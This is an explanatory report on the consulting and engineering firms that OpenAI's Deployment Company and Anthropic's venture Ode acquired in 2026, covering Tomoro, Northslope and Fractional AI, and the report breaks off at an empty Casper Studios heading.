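# The AI services firms bought by OpenAI's and Anthropic's ventures in 2026

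## The two ventures and the acquisition talks reported in May 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, each set up a company with private equity firms to help other businesses use AI models. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Deployment Company, also called The Deployment Company or DeployCo. Anthropic's had no public name until July, when it became Ode with Anthropic, or Ode for short. Both soon began buying smaller firms that already did this work. OpenAI's venture bought Tomoro and Northslope, and Anthropic's bought Fractional AI and Casper Studios.

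### What an AI services firm does

An AI services firm designs, builds and maintains AI systems for other businesses, usually on models that another company made. Businesses pay for this because a general model is of fairly little use to a company until somebody connects it to the company's records and fits it to how its employees already work.

Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), which announced its venture, gives the example of a network of physician practices whose clinicians spend hours a day on paperwork. This includes prior authorisations, the approvals that US health insurers require before they will pay for some treatments. Anthropic describes only the start of such a job, when engineers sit down with clinicians and IT staff and build tools that fit the existing workflow. For prior authorisations, the rest is easy enough to infer. A general model can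 write a competent request to an insurer, but it has no access to the patient's chart or the insurer's criteria, and its draft appears in a chat window instead of the software where the practice files its requests. The engineers would therefore connect the model to the records system, limit what it can read, supply the insurer's rules, and show the draft to the person who would otherwise have typed it. They would test the tool on real cases, and someone would have to keep it running when the insurer changes its form.

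OpenAI (2026) describes the same work in general terms in the announcement of its own venture. A project begins with a diagnosis of where AI would create the most value. The customer's managers and the engineers pick a few workflows, and the engineers then build, test and deploy systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls.

Model developers want someone to do this work because they earn money when customers use their models, and a customer whose pilot project failed has little reason to buy more. Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* mentions chief executives who had lost time and money on failed AI experiments. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026), Nicholas Lin, who runs Anthropic's products for financial services, spoke of "a big gap" between what AI can do and what the market gets from it. Anthropic already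 had an in-house team to help customers, but there was a limit to how much that team could grow. It also had consulting partners such as Accenture and Deloitte, which serve the world's largest enterprises. The new venture is for smaller companies that could use the technology but have nobody on staff to build with it. Anthropic gives community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as examples.

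### Forward deployed engineers

The people who do this work are often called forward deployed engineers, meaning engineers who work inside a customer's organisation to build and adapt software there. The title comes from Palantir, a US data-analysis software company whose first customers were American intelligence and defence agencies. *Forward-deployed Job Titles* (Hollands, 2026) dates it to 2011, when Palantir gave it to its solutions and integration engineers, who have rather low standing in most engineering departments. Palantir also called them "Deltas", after the army's Delta Force. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that Palantir had more Deltas than software engineers until 2016. A Palantir posting for the job describes 25 to 50% travel, building custom applications for one customer at a time, and dealing with everyone from daily users to executives.

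Joe Lonsdale, in *Why we built Palantir*, explains that the engineers Palantir sent to customers folded what they had built for one customer back into the company's core platform, so that later customers needed less custom work. "Products beat services", he writes. Lonsdale co-founded the company, so he is not a neutral source. Andrusko (2026), an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, doubts in *The Palantirization of everything* that most imitators can do the same. He argues that a company which copies only the embedded engineers will end up with thousands of one-off systems that it cannot maintain or upgrade, and with the thin margins of a consultancy. He adds that months of on-site engineering make sense where the stakes are very high, as in counterterrorism, but much less sense for a mid-sized company that wants to run its sales process 8% better.

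That objection is relevant to both ventures because mid-sized companies are Anthropic's declared market and a large part of what private equity firms own. Both ventures plan to address it by reusing work across clients. Axios reported that Anthropic's venture would develop deployment "templates" that engineers could take from one company to the next, and OpenAI likewise expects to generalise the solutions that work best. In May, neither company had yet shown that this would work. Anthropic's venture took the name Ode in July, and The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* later described the investors and AI developers as still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers.

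Gergely also criticized the job itself. In May, he argued in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the role was becoming indistinguishable from a consultant's because the new engineers would work in separate companies, away from the people who build the AI products. He mistakenly thought OpenAI was only a partner in its venture. OpenAI says that it owns a majority and controls the venture, and it promises to keep the venture's customers close to its research and product teams. Still, an engineer in a subsidiary is a step further from the product than one in OpenAI itself, and Gergely's doubt about whether lessons from customers will reach the people who build the products is reasonable.

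*One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) cites figures from the labour-data company Lightcast showing that postings for forward deployed engineers between January and August 2026 were more than 1,000% higher than in the same months of 2025, compared with 13% for technology jobs in general. Percentages that large usually start from a small base, but pay also suggests strong demand. The median advertised salary exceeded $188,000, compared with roughly $145,000 for ordinary software engineers, and some such posts at Anthropic paid up to $400,000. A venture that hired its whole staff one by one would compete with Google, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and its own parent, whereas buying a services firm gets it a team that already works together.

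### Private equity firms and their portfolio companies

A private equity firm buys companies with its clients' money and aims to sell them later at a profit. The companies it owns, wholly or partly, are called its portfolio companies. According to the US government's investor guide *Private Equity Funds*, the firm usually pools its clients' money in a fund, takes a controlling interest in a business, and takes part in managing it to raise its value. The investment often lasts ten years or more.

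Three people told Reuters in March that OpenAI and Anthropic were courting private equity firms because these firms control businesses and influence how they budget for software and AI (*Exclusive-OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say*, 2026). An agreement with one firm gives access to dozens of companies, which is much quicker than approaching each of them separately. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, but these are only possible customers, and none of them has to sign a contract.

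The private equity firms had their own reasons to invest in the ventures. Many of them own software companies whose business AI threatens, and Axios observed that many of their other companies do not know how to use AI well. An investor would get help for those companies and a share of the proceeds if the venture did well elsewhere.

It would also be on both sides of the sale, as part-owner of the seller and controlling owner of the buyer. *Private Equity Funds* discusses a similar arrangement, in which a private equity firm's affiliates sell services to its portfolio companies, as a possible conflict of interest, and notes that advisers must disclose such conflicts to their funds. Whether a minority stake makes a venture an "affiliate" is a legal question, but the part-owner has an incentive to steer work towards the venture either way.

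### From the first reports to the name Ode

The Information, a technology news site, first reported Anthropic's talks on 11 March 2026, citing one person involved in the discussions and another briefed on them. Reuters relayed the report in *Anthropic in talks with private equity firms on AI joint venture* but could not immediately verify it. The prospective partners included Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, and the planned venture would provide "Palantir-style" consulting to companies the investors owned. A dispute with the US government had disrupted the talks for a while, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because of its restrictions on military use of its models.

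On 16 March Reuters reported, citing four people, that OpenAI was in advanced talks with TPG, Advent International, Bain Capital and Brookfield Asset Management. It cited one person on Anthropic's discussions, who named Permira as a third firm involved. Permira was not among the backers Anthropic later announced. A day later Axios cited a source who expected OpenAI's venture to be a majority-owned subsidiary, with the private equity firms as minority investors and first customers. The ownership turned out that way. Axios also cited Avanade as a precedent. Microsoft and Accenture formed that joint venture in 2000 to install Microsoft's products in large enterprises, and Accenture eventually took control of it.

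On 4 May, Anthropic announced a new, unnamed AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. OpenAI launched the Deployment Company on 11 May with 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators, led by TPG, and announced an agreement to buy Tomoro the same day. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman announced the name of Anthropic's venture, Ode with Anthropic, in a joint release on 15 July (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). The venture had owned Fractional AI since May, and it bought Casper Studios in August (Millward, 2026).

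### The Reuters report of 5 May

Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic ventures in talks to buy AI services firms, sources say*, published on 5 May between the two launches, was the first public report that the ventures intended to grow by acquisition. It drew on people who asked for anonymity because the information was private. The number of sources varies by claim, and Reuters gives no number for the most important claims.

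| Claim in the report | Whom Reuters cites |
|---|---|
| Both ventures were in talks to buy services companies that help businesses deploy AI | People familiar with the matter, no number |
| OpenAI's venture was at an advanced stage on three deals | People familiar with the matter, no number |
| The AI companies wanted to bring in hundreds of engineers and consultants | Five people |
| Most of the capital raised through the ventures was likely to fund purchases of engineering services and consulting firms | "The people", no number |
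| OpenAI would announce The Deployment Company later that week | One person |

OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. The report named no targets and gave no prices. It also did not break down the hundreds of engineers and consultants by venture or indicate how far Anthropic's talks had progressed.

Later events support some of this reporting. The single-source claim was off by a few days, since 5 May was a Tuesday and OpenAI's announcement came the following Monday. The three advanced deals are harder to check. OpenAI announced its purchase of Tomoro within a week and of Northslope in July. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) counted Northslope as the second purchase since May. Reuters did not name the firms, so Northslope may or may not have been among the three. At least one of the three deals had stalled, fallen through or stayed private by July.

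OpenAI's venture had about $4 billion and Anthropic's had $1.5 billion. OpenAI confirmed that it would use its venture's capital to expand operations and acquire firms, but it did not say how much would go to each, so the word "most" still rests on the anonymous sources. Anthropic's announcement of 4 May does not mention acquisitions. The closest on-the-record comment from that side came from Jon Gray, the president of Blackstone, who told Reuters that the venture would help by "expanding the number of highly skilled implementation partners", which it could do by hiring people or buying firms.

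Reuters also pointed out that the talks were awkward for both companies, because sellers often present enterprise AI as a high-margin software business that could make consultants unnecessary, yet its two leading developers were trying to acquire hundreds of them.

### Which deals count

The deals covered here are purchases by the two ventures. OpenAI's announcement names the parent as Tomoro's buyer ("OpenAI has agreed to acquire Tomoro"), but it also says Tomoro's staff will join the Deployment Company once the deal closes, and Gergely called the deal that company's first acquisition. This report therefore counts a purchase that a parent makes to staff its venture as the venture's.

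This report excludes product companies that OpenAI and Anthropic bought for their own use. In June OpenAI said it would acquire Ona, a start-up whose software runs and coordinates work in the cloud. *OpenAI to acquire Ona to expand Codex for persistent agent work* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the aim as making Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, better at long tasks. The Deployment Company had no part in the deal. Anthropic likewise bought Stainless, which makes tools for software developers, for its own use. The report also excludes services firms that other buyers acquired, such as Faculty, a London company that helps corporate clients adopt AI. Accenture finished buying Faculty in March.

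## The firms bought by OpenAI's venture

The Deployment Company's first two purchases were young firms that had each grown by working with a larger company's technology. On the day OpenAI launched the venture, it agreed to buy Tomoro, which had worked with OpenAI since 2023. Northslope, which had built its business on Palantir's software, followed on 8 July 2026.

### Tomoro

Tomoro is a consulting and engineering firm that launched in October 2023 "in alliance with OpenAI", according to AI Magazine (2026). The firm uses the same phrase in the event listing *Tomoro AI*, where it says it helps enterprises put AI into regular use.

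Reports differ on where Tomoro comes from. Greenberg, in *OpenAI Acquires Scottish AI Firm Tomoro in $4bn Deployment Drive*, writes that it began in Edinburgh, and other Scottish outlets also treat it as a local firm. AI Magazine and the investing newsletter Market Briefs place it in London, and Market Briefs lists other offices in Edinburgh, Manchester, Singapore, Sydney and Melbourne. London is probably right. In ScotlandIS's *Tomoro AI to Invest £4 Million in Creating 20 Jobs in Edinburgh*, published by June 2024, managing director Ed Broussard mentioned projects that Tomoro was already running "from our London office" while it recruited in Scotland.

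Broussard co-founded Tomoro with at least two others, Sam Netherwood, who heads design, and Albert Phelps, who directs research and development. Phelps spoke for Tomoro at a technology summit in Singapore on 21 May, ten days after OpenAI announced the purchase, according to a Channel NewsAsia item on the jobs site Simplify. He discussed how companies can move from experimenting with AI to deploying it, which is roughly the service the Deployment Company offers.

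Broussard had earlier co-founded Mudano, a data and AI consultancy for financial services that Accenture bought in 2020. He set up a research department for it in Edinburgh in 2018. In its early days, Tomoro predicted that within five years AI would make a three-day working week possible with no loss of income. It presented the 20 Edinburgh jobs, with salaries of up to £135,000, as part of its plan to achieve this, but OpenAI's announcement of the purchase does not mention the three-day week.

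The firm grew quickly. Tomoro had more than 100 people by the time it opened a bigger Edinburgh office, an opening Turner describes in *Tomoro Opens New Edinburgh Site With £10m Growth Commitment*. The company said it had quadrupled its headcount and increased its monthly revenue more than tenfold in a year, and it pledged £10 million over three years to more than double its staff. It gave no revenue amount in pounds, and a firm that young would have started from a low base. Market Briefs repeated both growth figures after the sale, but this is not independent evidence. The headcount is easier to believe, since OpenAI put it at about 150 in May.

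Tomoro's customers were much better known than Tomoro. In May OpenAI named the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the mobile game studio Supercell. Turner adds the investment manager Fidelity International, and Market Briefs adds the NBA and Red Bull. OpenAI did not say what Tomoro had built for Tesco, only that Tomoro's projects for such companies were "mission-critical" and had to be reliable from the start. Futurescot, a Scottish technology news site, also lists tools that help unnamed pharmaceutical companies with research and drug development.

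Tomoro built support agents for Supercell that answer players' questions inside games such as Clash of Clans and Brawl Stars. Futurescot describes them as serving "hundreds of millions of users", while Market Briefs reports that the agent handled 110 million users within 12 weeks of launch. Both could be true if the larger number includes everyone who plays the games and the smaller one only those who used the agent. The smaller number averages about 1.3 million new users a day, which is possible for a help function inside very popular games, but "handled" may include people who opened it and typed nothing.

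### How the Virgin Atlantic Concierge works

Virgin Atlantic's Concierge, an AI travel agent on the websites of the airline and its package-holiday business, has the fullest public description of any Tomoro system. When Virgin Atlantic announced the full rollout ahead of a new mobile app planned for 2026, it said that OpenAI powered the Concierge and that Tomoro was its partner in building it. AltexSoft's *Virgin Atlantic Launches Travel Concierge with OpenAI* reports that OpenAI provided the core AI, and that Tomoro handled the custom development and connected it to the airline's systems.

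Tomoro began the project with a proof of concept that took about six weeks, Netherwood told The Register in an interview summarised in Briefly's *Virgin Airways AI travel bot*. The aim was to find out whether customers would get anything valuable from talking to an AI agent, and what the experience would feel like. The prototype used OpenAI's real-time speech-to-speech model, which takes in speech and produces speech directly. The model answers fast and sounds natural, but Netherwood said there were still "question marks around the intelligence of that model".

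From these accounts, the public version works roughly like this:

1. A customer taps, types or talks. If they talk, software has to turn the recording into text before anything else can happen, so spoken requests take longer than typed ones.
2. An OpenAI model interprets the request, together with any preferences the customer has mentioned. Virgin Atlantic's screenshots show one customer asking about the baggage allowance for infants and another getting a suggestion for an anniversary trip to the Maldives.
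3. When the answer depends on current flight information, the model requests it through the airline's APIs, the interfaces that let one program ask another for data or tell it to do something.
4. The Concierge replies in text or synthetic speech and recommends flights or holidays.
5. If the customer wants to go ahead, the Concierge can complete the booking through the APIs. AltexSoft lists flights, holiday packages, seats, meals and reward flights for members of Flying Club, the airline's loyalty scheme.

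The delay in the first step suggests that Tomoro used slower, text-based models for at least some spoken requests, perhaps because Netherwood had doubts about the fast speech-to-speech model. Briefly still lists that model as part of the finished service, so the exact arrangement is unclear.

A services firm probably earns most of its fee in the third and fifth steps. According to Briefly, an agent of this kind needs full access to the APIs to be useful beyond a set of pre-written paths. Without that access, for example, a chatbot can't check whether a flight has seats. The people who set up the access have to understand both the model and the airline's booking systems, and decide what the model may do without approval. AI Magazine reports that Tomoro also worked with the airline to adapt its style of service to a chat window.

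Virgin Atlantic's finance chief, Oliver Byers, told OpenAI in an interview that the airline judges the Concierge by shorter waits at its customer centre, how many customers manage without staff, and revenue growth. The airline's launch release has no figures for any of these, so it is evidence that Tomoro can get a system into public use, but not that the system pays for itself.

### What the alliance with OpenAI meant for the purchase

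The Virgin Atlantic project also shows how the alliance worked. The airline, which already had a separate agreement with OpenAI, approached Tomoro, and Netherwood said this was how the three came together. OpenAI supplied the models and Tomoro made them useful to the airline. Nicolai Skabo, an OpenAI manager, then praised the result in the airline's press release. An alliance need not involve ownership, and OpenAI's announcement of the purchase does not mention any earlier stake in Tomoro.

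This history probably made Tomoro a safer purchase than a firm OpenAI had never worked with. A services firm's main asset is its people, and outsiders have trouble judging how good they are, but OpenAI had seen Tomoro's work for a customer they shared. Tomoro's engineers already knew OpenAI's models, and the systems they maintained for Virgin Atlantic ran on those models, so neither the staff nor that customer had to switch. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* calls the purchase smart because it gave the venture a running start. OpenAI gave much the same reason, saying the team would help customers move faster from choosing a use for AI to running it in production.

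Constellation Research saw a "nil" chance that the Deployment Company would use Anthropic's models, even where they were the better choice, and expected executives to see the arrangement as lock-in. The objection seems right for new customers, who can hardly expect a company that OpenAI controls to recommend Claude. It matters less for Tomoro's existing customers, because they had hired a firm that advertised its alliance with OpenAI. But they lost the possibility that Tomoro would end the alliance if another developer's models became better, which it cannot do as a subsidiary.

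Tomoro explained the sale in a LinkedIn post that Greenberg quotes: "Our belief hasn't changed, but the scale of the mission has." Announcing the deal, its lawyers at Travers Smith called Tomoro the venture's "founding acquisition" and spoke of "genuine strategic alignment". The Travers Smith team also advised on Tomoro's share option schemes. Share options let employees buy shares at a set price, so some of the staff, as well as the founders, probably stood to make money from the sale. Neither OpenAI nor Travers Smith disclosed the price.

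### Northslope

OpenAI gave Axios the exclusive on its second purchase, Northslope. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* describes the company as an applied AI firm whose founders came from Palantir. This is accurate, but Northslope's connection to Palantir is closer than the description suggests.

Palantir alumni founded Northslope in 2024. Its chief executive, Bill Ward, had been a forward deployed engineer at Palantir, and the firm built applications on Palantir's platforms for companies that used them. Of the three platforms, Foundry brings a company's scattered data together, Gotham does similar work for defence and intelligence agencies, and AIP connects language models to the data. In December 2025 Northslope announced that Palantir had made it the first member of its top partner tier, Vanguard: Elite. Palantir's head of commercial business, Ted Mabrey, said Northslope's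 growth put it "in a category of their own".

Northslope's funding also came from people with ties to Palantir. On 29 January 2026 the firm announced a $22 million round led by Friends & Family Capital, whose founding partner Colin Anderson used to be Palantir's chief financial officer, and Goldcrest Capital, whose founder Adam Ross was Palantir's first independent board member. A Palantir co-founder, unnamed in the announcement, also took part. Anderson predicted that the business technology of the AI age would be "the Palantir operating system plus Northslope's mission-specific applications". OpenAI agreed to buy Northslope less than six months after the funding announcement.

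#### What Northslope builds

Northslope calls itself a software company, but Simplify's *Northslope Technologies* describes mostly services. The firm sets up Palantir's software for new customers, builds specific applications for existing ones, manages the platform for them, and lends engineers to their internal teams. According to Simplify, it can produce a basic working version in days and measurable results in weeks. Northslope does both software and services work, but enough of it is services to count the company as an AI services firm.

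Ward's case for building on Palantir rests on its "ontology", a model of the customer's business in which each patient, machine or order is an object that software can look up and act on, along with its links to other objects. A language model that has only documents must work out that two differently labelled records refer to the same turbine. With an ontology, somebody has already done that work. Ward said that "ontology-first AI" was the only option for companies that want to lead their industries for the next hundred years. The hundred-year timeframe may be an exaggeration, but the method solves the real problem of connecting a model to company records. The Deployment Company was set up to work on the same problem.

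Northslope also claimed to avoid the problem Andrusko raised, of one-off systems that nobody can maintain. In its January release, it promised the precision of custom software with the speed, cost structure and maintainability of a standard product. If true, this would be very valuable to a venture that hopes to reuse its work across clients. But the release contains no evidence on maintenance or profit margins, and Anderson, the person best placed to vouch for the claim publicly, had just invested.

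OpenAI may also have wanted Northslope's way of charging. According to a Simplify summary of the firm's June 2026 announcement, Northslope bases its contracts on customers' results rather than hours worked or the number of engineers. Consultancies have talked about this for years, but it is hard to do because the supplier takes on the risk that the project fails for reasons outside its control.

#### Customers and growth

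Northslope named no customers in its December and January releases. In January, it said that its products help doctors catch cancer earlier, aerospace manufacturers build better rockets, and energy producers supply more renewable power. In December, it listed healthcare, energy, manufacturing, financial services and national security as the industries of customers it shared with Palantir. Secrecy is normal in national security, but it makes Northslope's record harder to check than that of Tomoro, whose most visible product is open to anyone on an airline's website.

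Simplify states that Northslope's revenue grew nearly sevenfold in 2025. The original source is the funding release of 29 January, in which Northslope said it "grew revenue nearly 7x" in a "breakout year". The release doesn't give the starting figure. Northslope started in 2024, so the comparison is with its first year, and possibly with only part of a year. Revenue could have grown from $1 million to $7 million or from $5 million to $35 million, which would be a large difference to a buyer. Later articles repeat the sevenfold figure without adding any information about it.

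Northslope was still expanding when OpenAI bought it. On 18 June it announced an office in Abu Dhabi under a new managing partner, Harvey Young, adding to its offices in Denver, New York and London. A founding team of six engineers had been there since March, and the office was meant to serve governments as well as companies. The announcement opens by describing Northslope as a company founded by Palantir alumni that builds "mission-specific software". Announcements in December and January had opened by calling it "Palantir-native" and "purpose-built for the Palantir operating system". Northslope may have changed the description to prepare for an owner with its own platform, or the change may have been a routine edit.

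#### Why OpenAI wanted it

OpenAI's side said the deal was meant to add capacity. Axios reported that it brings the number of forward deployed engineers at the Deployment Company into the hundreds. Axios also offered its own explanation: leading models have become so similar that developers now compete on helping customers use them. TNW's *OpenAI buys Northslope to put its engineers inside your business* argues that OpenAI "buys the method as much as the people".

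That is partly true, but OpenAI was not new to the method. Zhao (赵) writes in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that relays a Wall Street Journal report, that the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, had previously led a team of more than 100 forward deployed engineers inside OpenAI. OpenAI needed more people who could already do the job. Former Palantir engineers are among the most experienced available, and buying Northslope brought in a group of them at once, along with their contacts in industries such as energy and aerospace, where Tomoro was less visible.

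Axios' story does not include Northslope's reasons for selling, or cover what will happen to applications that run on Palantir's software once OpenAI owns the firm that maintains them. The two technologies can work together, since Palantir's platforms organise data that OpenAI's models can read and act on. But Northslope's standing as a top partner depended on Palantir, and Simplify lists that dependence among the firm's main risks. Palantir now has to decide how much to favour a partner owned by a company that sells similar work to similar customers.

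### How the two firms compare

| | Tomoro | Northslope |
|---|---|---|
| Started | October 2023 | 2024 |
| Main office | London, by most accounts | Denver |
| Other offices | Edinburgh, Manchester, Singapore, Sydney, Melbourne | New York, London, Abu Dhabi |
| Founders' background | Broussard co-founded Mudano, a data and AI consultancy | Former Palantir engineers |
| Builds on | OpenAI's models | Palantir's Foundry, Gotham and AIP |
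| Typical work | Customer service and travel agents, research tools | Applications for industrial, medical and government operations |
| Customers | Tesco, Virgin Atlantic, Supercell, Fidelity International and others | Unnamed organisations in healthcare, aerospace, energy, finance and national security |
| Growth claimed before the sale | Monthly revenue up more than tenfold in a year | Revenue up nearly sevenfold in a year |

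The two firms overlap little. London is the only city where both had an office. Tomoro gave the Deployment Company a base in Britain and the Asia-Pacific region, and Northslope gave it one in the United States and the Gulf. Tomoro's best-known systems talk to the public, so they need to sound right and handle very large numbers of users. Northslope's applications seem to be mostly for a customer's own specialists, so they have fewer users, but a wrong answer about a tumour or a rocket part could do far more harm.

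Their growth figures cannot be compared, because Tomoro measured monthly revenue and Northslope apparently measured annual revenue, the periods differ, and neither firm gave a starting amount. The figures show only that both firms had started small and were growing fast.

Neither firm's customers closely resembled the companies that private equity firms typically own. Tesco and Fidelity International are very large, and Northslope described its customers as "world-changing organizations". A regional manufacturer with a few hundred employees has a smaller budget and probably messier records. Work for big companies is good preparation, but it doesn't show that either team can do the job cheaply enough for a mid-sized company.

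### The search for a third deal

OpenAI has announced at most two of the three advanced deals that Reuters reported in May. A web search and a news search on 6 December 2026 found no third purchase by the Deployment Company and did not find the name of another target. Neither search was specifically for reports of failed talks, so both could have missed a brief item about a collapsed deal.

One account would make the gap bigger. Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose article carries the byline of an AI model, wrote on 12 May that talks on three "additional" acquisitions besides Tomoro were under way as of 7 May, citing PYMNTS, a payments news site. "Additional" is probably a mistake. OpenAI had not yet announced Tomoro on 7 May, so there was no public deal to add the three to, and both the number and the timing match the Reuters report from two days earlier. It is much more likely that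 PYMNTS was repeating Reuters' figure of three and that Tomoro, which signed within the week, was one of them.

It is still unknown whether Northslope was another, and Axios does not connect it to the talks in May. Two months is long enough to complete an advanced negotiation or to start and finish a new one. The Abu Dhabi opening in June doesn't settle the question, since a firm being sold has good reason to carry on as normal. One deal is still unaccounted for if Northslope was on Reuters' list, and two if it was not.

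Later coverage does not identify the missing services firm. Zhao's article, from late July, names only Tomoro and Northslope as the Deployment Company's purchases. OpenAI itself kept buying companies, but for its own products, as it had with Ona in June. On 4 November OpenAI said it would acquire Pierre Computer Company, which makes tools for storing and reviewing code. The Codex app already used Pierre's software to display files and changes. Pierre is not the missing firm, because it sells products to developers and OpenAI wanted it for Codex.

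The most likely explanation is that at least one set of talks ended or stalled. Buyers and sellers often disagree over price or over what they find in each other's books, and Reuters' anonymous sources may also have thought the deals were closer than they were. A secret purchase is possible but less likely. OpenAI made Tomoro the centrepiece of the venture's launch and gave Axios the Northslope news as an exclusive, and a company trying to convince customers that it has enough engineers has little reason to hide a third team. It could have quietly bought a firm of ten or twenty people, but sources had mentioned the deal alongside plans to bring in hundreds.

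## The firms bought by Anthropic's venture

Anthropic's venture bought its first firm, Fractional AI of San Francisco, on 21 May 2026, only 17 days after Anthropic announced the venture and before it had a name. Fractional AI's founders went on to run the venture. On 20 August the venture, by then named Ode and already working for clients, bought Casper Studios, a much smaller addition.

### Fractional AI

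Chris Taylor, Eddie Siegel and Travis May founded Fractional AI in 2024. They had worked together at LiveRamp, a data connectivity company, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026). Taylor and Siegel later helped launch a data integration platform that Samba TV bought in 2019, and May founded Datavant, a healthcare data logistics company, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Makes First Acquisition for Enterprise AI Push*. All three founders had therefore spent years moving data between systems, which is also a large part of making a general model useful inside a company.

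Fractional builds custom generative AI systems and specializes in moving them from experiment into everyday use, a step where many corporate AI projects stall. A prototype can look impressive on twenty tidy documents, but in everyday use the system must also handle bad scans and missing fields, and employees need to know when not to trust it. SiliconANGLE contrasts this kind of work with that of traditional consultants, who often leave the client with slides and a roadmap.

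In spring 2026, about two months before its own sale, Fractional AI acquired Fabius, a start-up founded in 2020 that had been through the accelerator Y Combinator. According to Pulse 2.0's *Fractional AI Acquires Fabius To Expand Applied AI Services*, Fabius had early experience using generative and embedding-based models in service businesses. (Embeddings turn a text into a list of numbers, so that software can find other texts with a similar meaning.) Anthropic's venture therefore got what remained of Fabius when it bought Fractional.

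Many of Fractional's customers belonged to private equity firms, including two of the firms behind the venture. The buyers' joint release, Hellman & Friedman's *The AI-Native Enterprise Services Firm Backed by Anthropic* (2026), quotes Rodney Zemmel, head of Blackstone's operating team, on Fractional's work "across the Blackstone portfolio". In the same release, Tarim Wasim, a partner at Hellman & Friedman, referred to Fractional's success in that firm's portfolio. Neither named a company or gave a result.

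PYMNTS names only one such customer, Datasite, which belongs to a different private equity firm, CapVest Partners of London. Datasite sells software for mergers and other investment deals. In July 2025 it bought Blueflame AI, whose software agents search and process documents for dealmakers, according to its lawyers at Willkie (2025). Datasite used Fractional even though it had AI products of its own, which suggests that demand for firms like Fractional goes beyond companies without technical staff.

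Fractional's new ownership could also matter to Datasite's owner, CapVest, which is not among the venture's announced backers. Before the sale, CapVest could regard Fractional as a neutral supplier. Afterwards, Datasite would be giving business, and possibly access to its records, to a firm that CapVest's competitors partly own. Some private equity firms may not mind this, but others probably will.

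### How Fractional became the core of Ode

The buyers called Fractional the "founding operational centerpiece" of the new company. When the venture launched as Ode in July, Taylor became its chief executive and Siegel its chief technology officer, the same jobs they had held at Fractional. The launch release from Hellman & Friedman and its partners describes Fractional's team and engineers from Anthropic as Ode's operational core. It does not mention a role for May, the third founder.

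Anthropic and its partners had money and possible customers but had announced no management team, so they bought Fractional, which came with one. In practice, Ode is Fractional with new owners, far more money and some people from Anthropic. OpenAI's Deployment Company, by contrast, already had a technology chief from OpenAI and bought firms for their engineers.

The private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman were in a good position to judge Fractional because they had already seen its work in their own companies. Zemmel said there was "no better team", though buyers usually say this. OpenAI had a similar advantage with Tomoro. Anthropic's own experience of Fractional is less clear, because Fractional had been working as a partner of Anthropic's main rival. To make up for this, Fractional's engineers were to work from the first day with Anthropic's Applied AI organisation, which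 helps customers use Claude.

Anthropic already had access to plenty of consultants. Two days before the Fractional announcement, KPMG had agreed to give its 276,000 employees access to Claude, SiliconANGLE reports, and Anthropic had made KPMG its preferred partner for private equity. Earlier in May, PwC had promised to train 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Fractional was tiny by comparison, so the attraction must have been the kind of people it employed, whom Taylor and Siegel described as "AI engineers and former founders".

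The timing was still a little awkward for KPMG, which had just become Anthropic's preferred partner for private equity when Anthropic and three large private equity firms bought a firm to serve their portfolio companies. There may well be enough work for both, but the investors have an incentive to favour their own venture over KPMG.

### The end of Fractional's partnership with OpenAI

The sale ended Fractional AI's 11-month partnership with OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026) reported this on the day of the announcement, citing people familiar with the terms, but the buyers' release does not mention it. An 11-month partnership would have started around June 2025. At the time of the Fabius deal, Fractional still described itself in its own press release as "An OpenAI partner".

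None of these reports explains what the partnership involved. The best available guide is an announcement from another small firm, deepsense.ai, when it became an official OpenAI services partner. *Announcing deepsense.ai's Services Partnership with OpenAI* lists the expected benefits as early access to new capabilities, technical help from OpenAI's solution engineers, and a closer view of OpenAI's plans. The partner builds systems for its clients on OpenAI's programming interface and ChatGPT Enterprise. Fractional probably gave up roughly the same arrangement, though its terms may have been different.

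If so, the partnership could hardly have survived the sale. OpenAI would have been showing unreleased products to a company that Anthropic partly owned, and Anthropic would have been paying for a team that advertised its closeness to OpenAI. Bloomberg's sources don't say which side insisted on ending it.

Fractional may have kept using OpenAI's models after the partnership ended. TNW's *Anthropic’s enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months* describes Ode as "Claude-first", with rival models used where Claude does not fit. Fractional's older clients may therefore still have systems that run on OpenAI's models, and Ode's staff may still maintain those systems.

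The episode showed OpenAI how little control a partnership gives a model developer over a services firm. A developer can train, brief and promote a partner for a year and then lose it to a buyer. OpenAI also had formal ties to Tomoro, which it had secured ten days earlier by buying the firm.

A good team also doesn't seem to be tied to one developer's models. Fractional spent most of a year presenting itself as an OpenAI partner, and Anthropic still considered it the right foundation for a company whose purpose is to sell Claude. Such engineers presumably know mostly about messy data, testing and getting employees to use the result, and that knowledge applies to any good model. This makes them more valuable, because both developers can bid for them.

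Fractional's customers probably also influenced its decision to switch. Fractional gets much of its work from companies owned by Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with both, perhaps stronger than its reason to stay close to a supplier of models. If that is why Fractional switched, Anthropic's choice of investors helped it win the firm.

The loss of one partner is weak evidence of a bidding war, though. Nobody has reported that OpenAI tried to buy Fractional or to keep it. OpenAI also has many other partners in its Partner Network, including Accenture, so losing a two-year-old firm was unlikely to hurt its sales much.

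### Casper Studios

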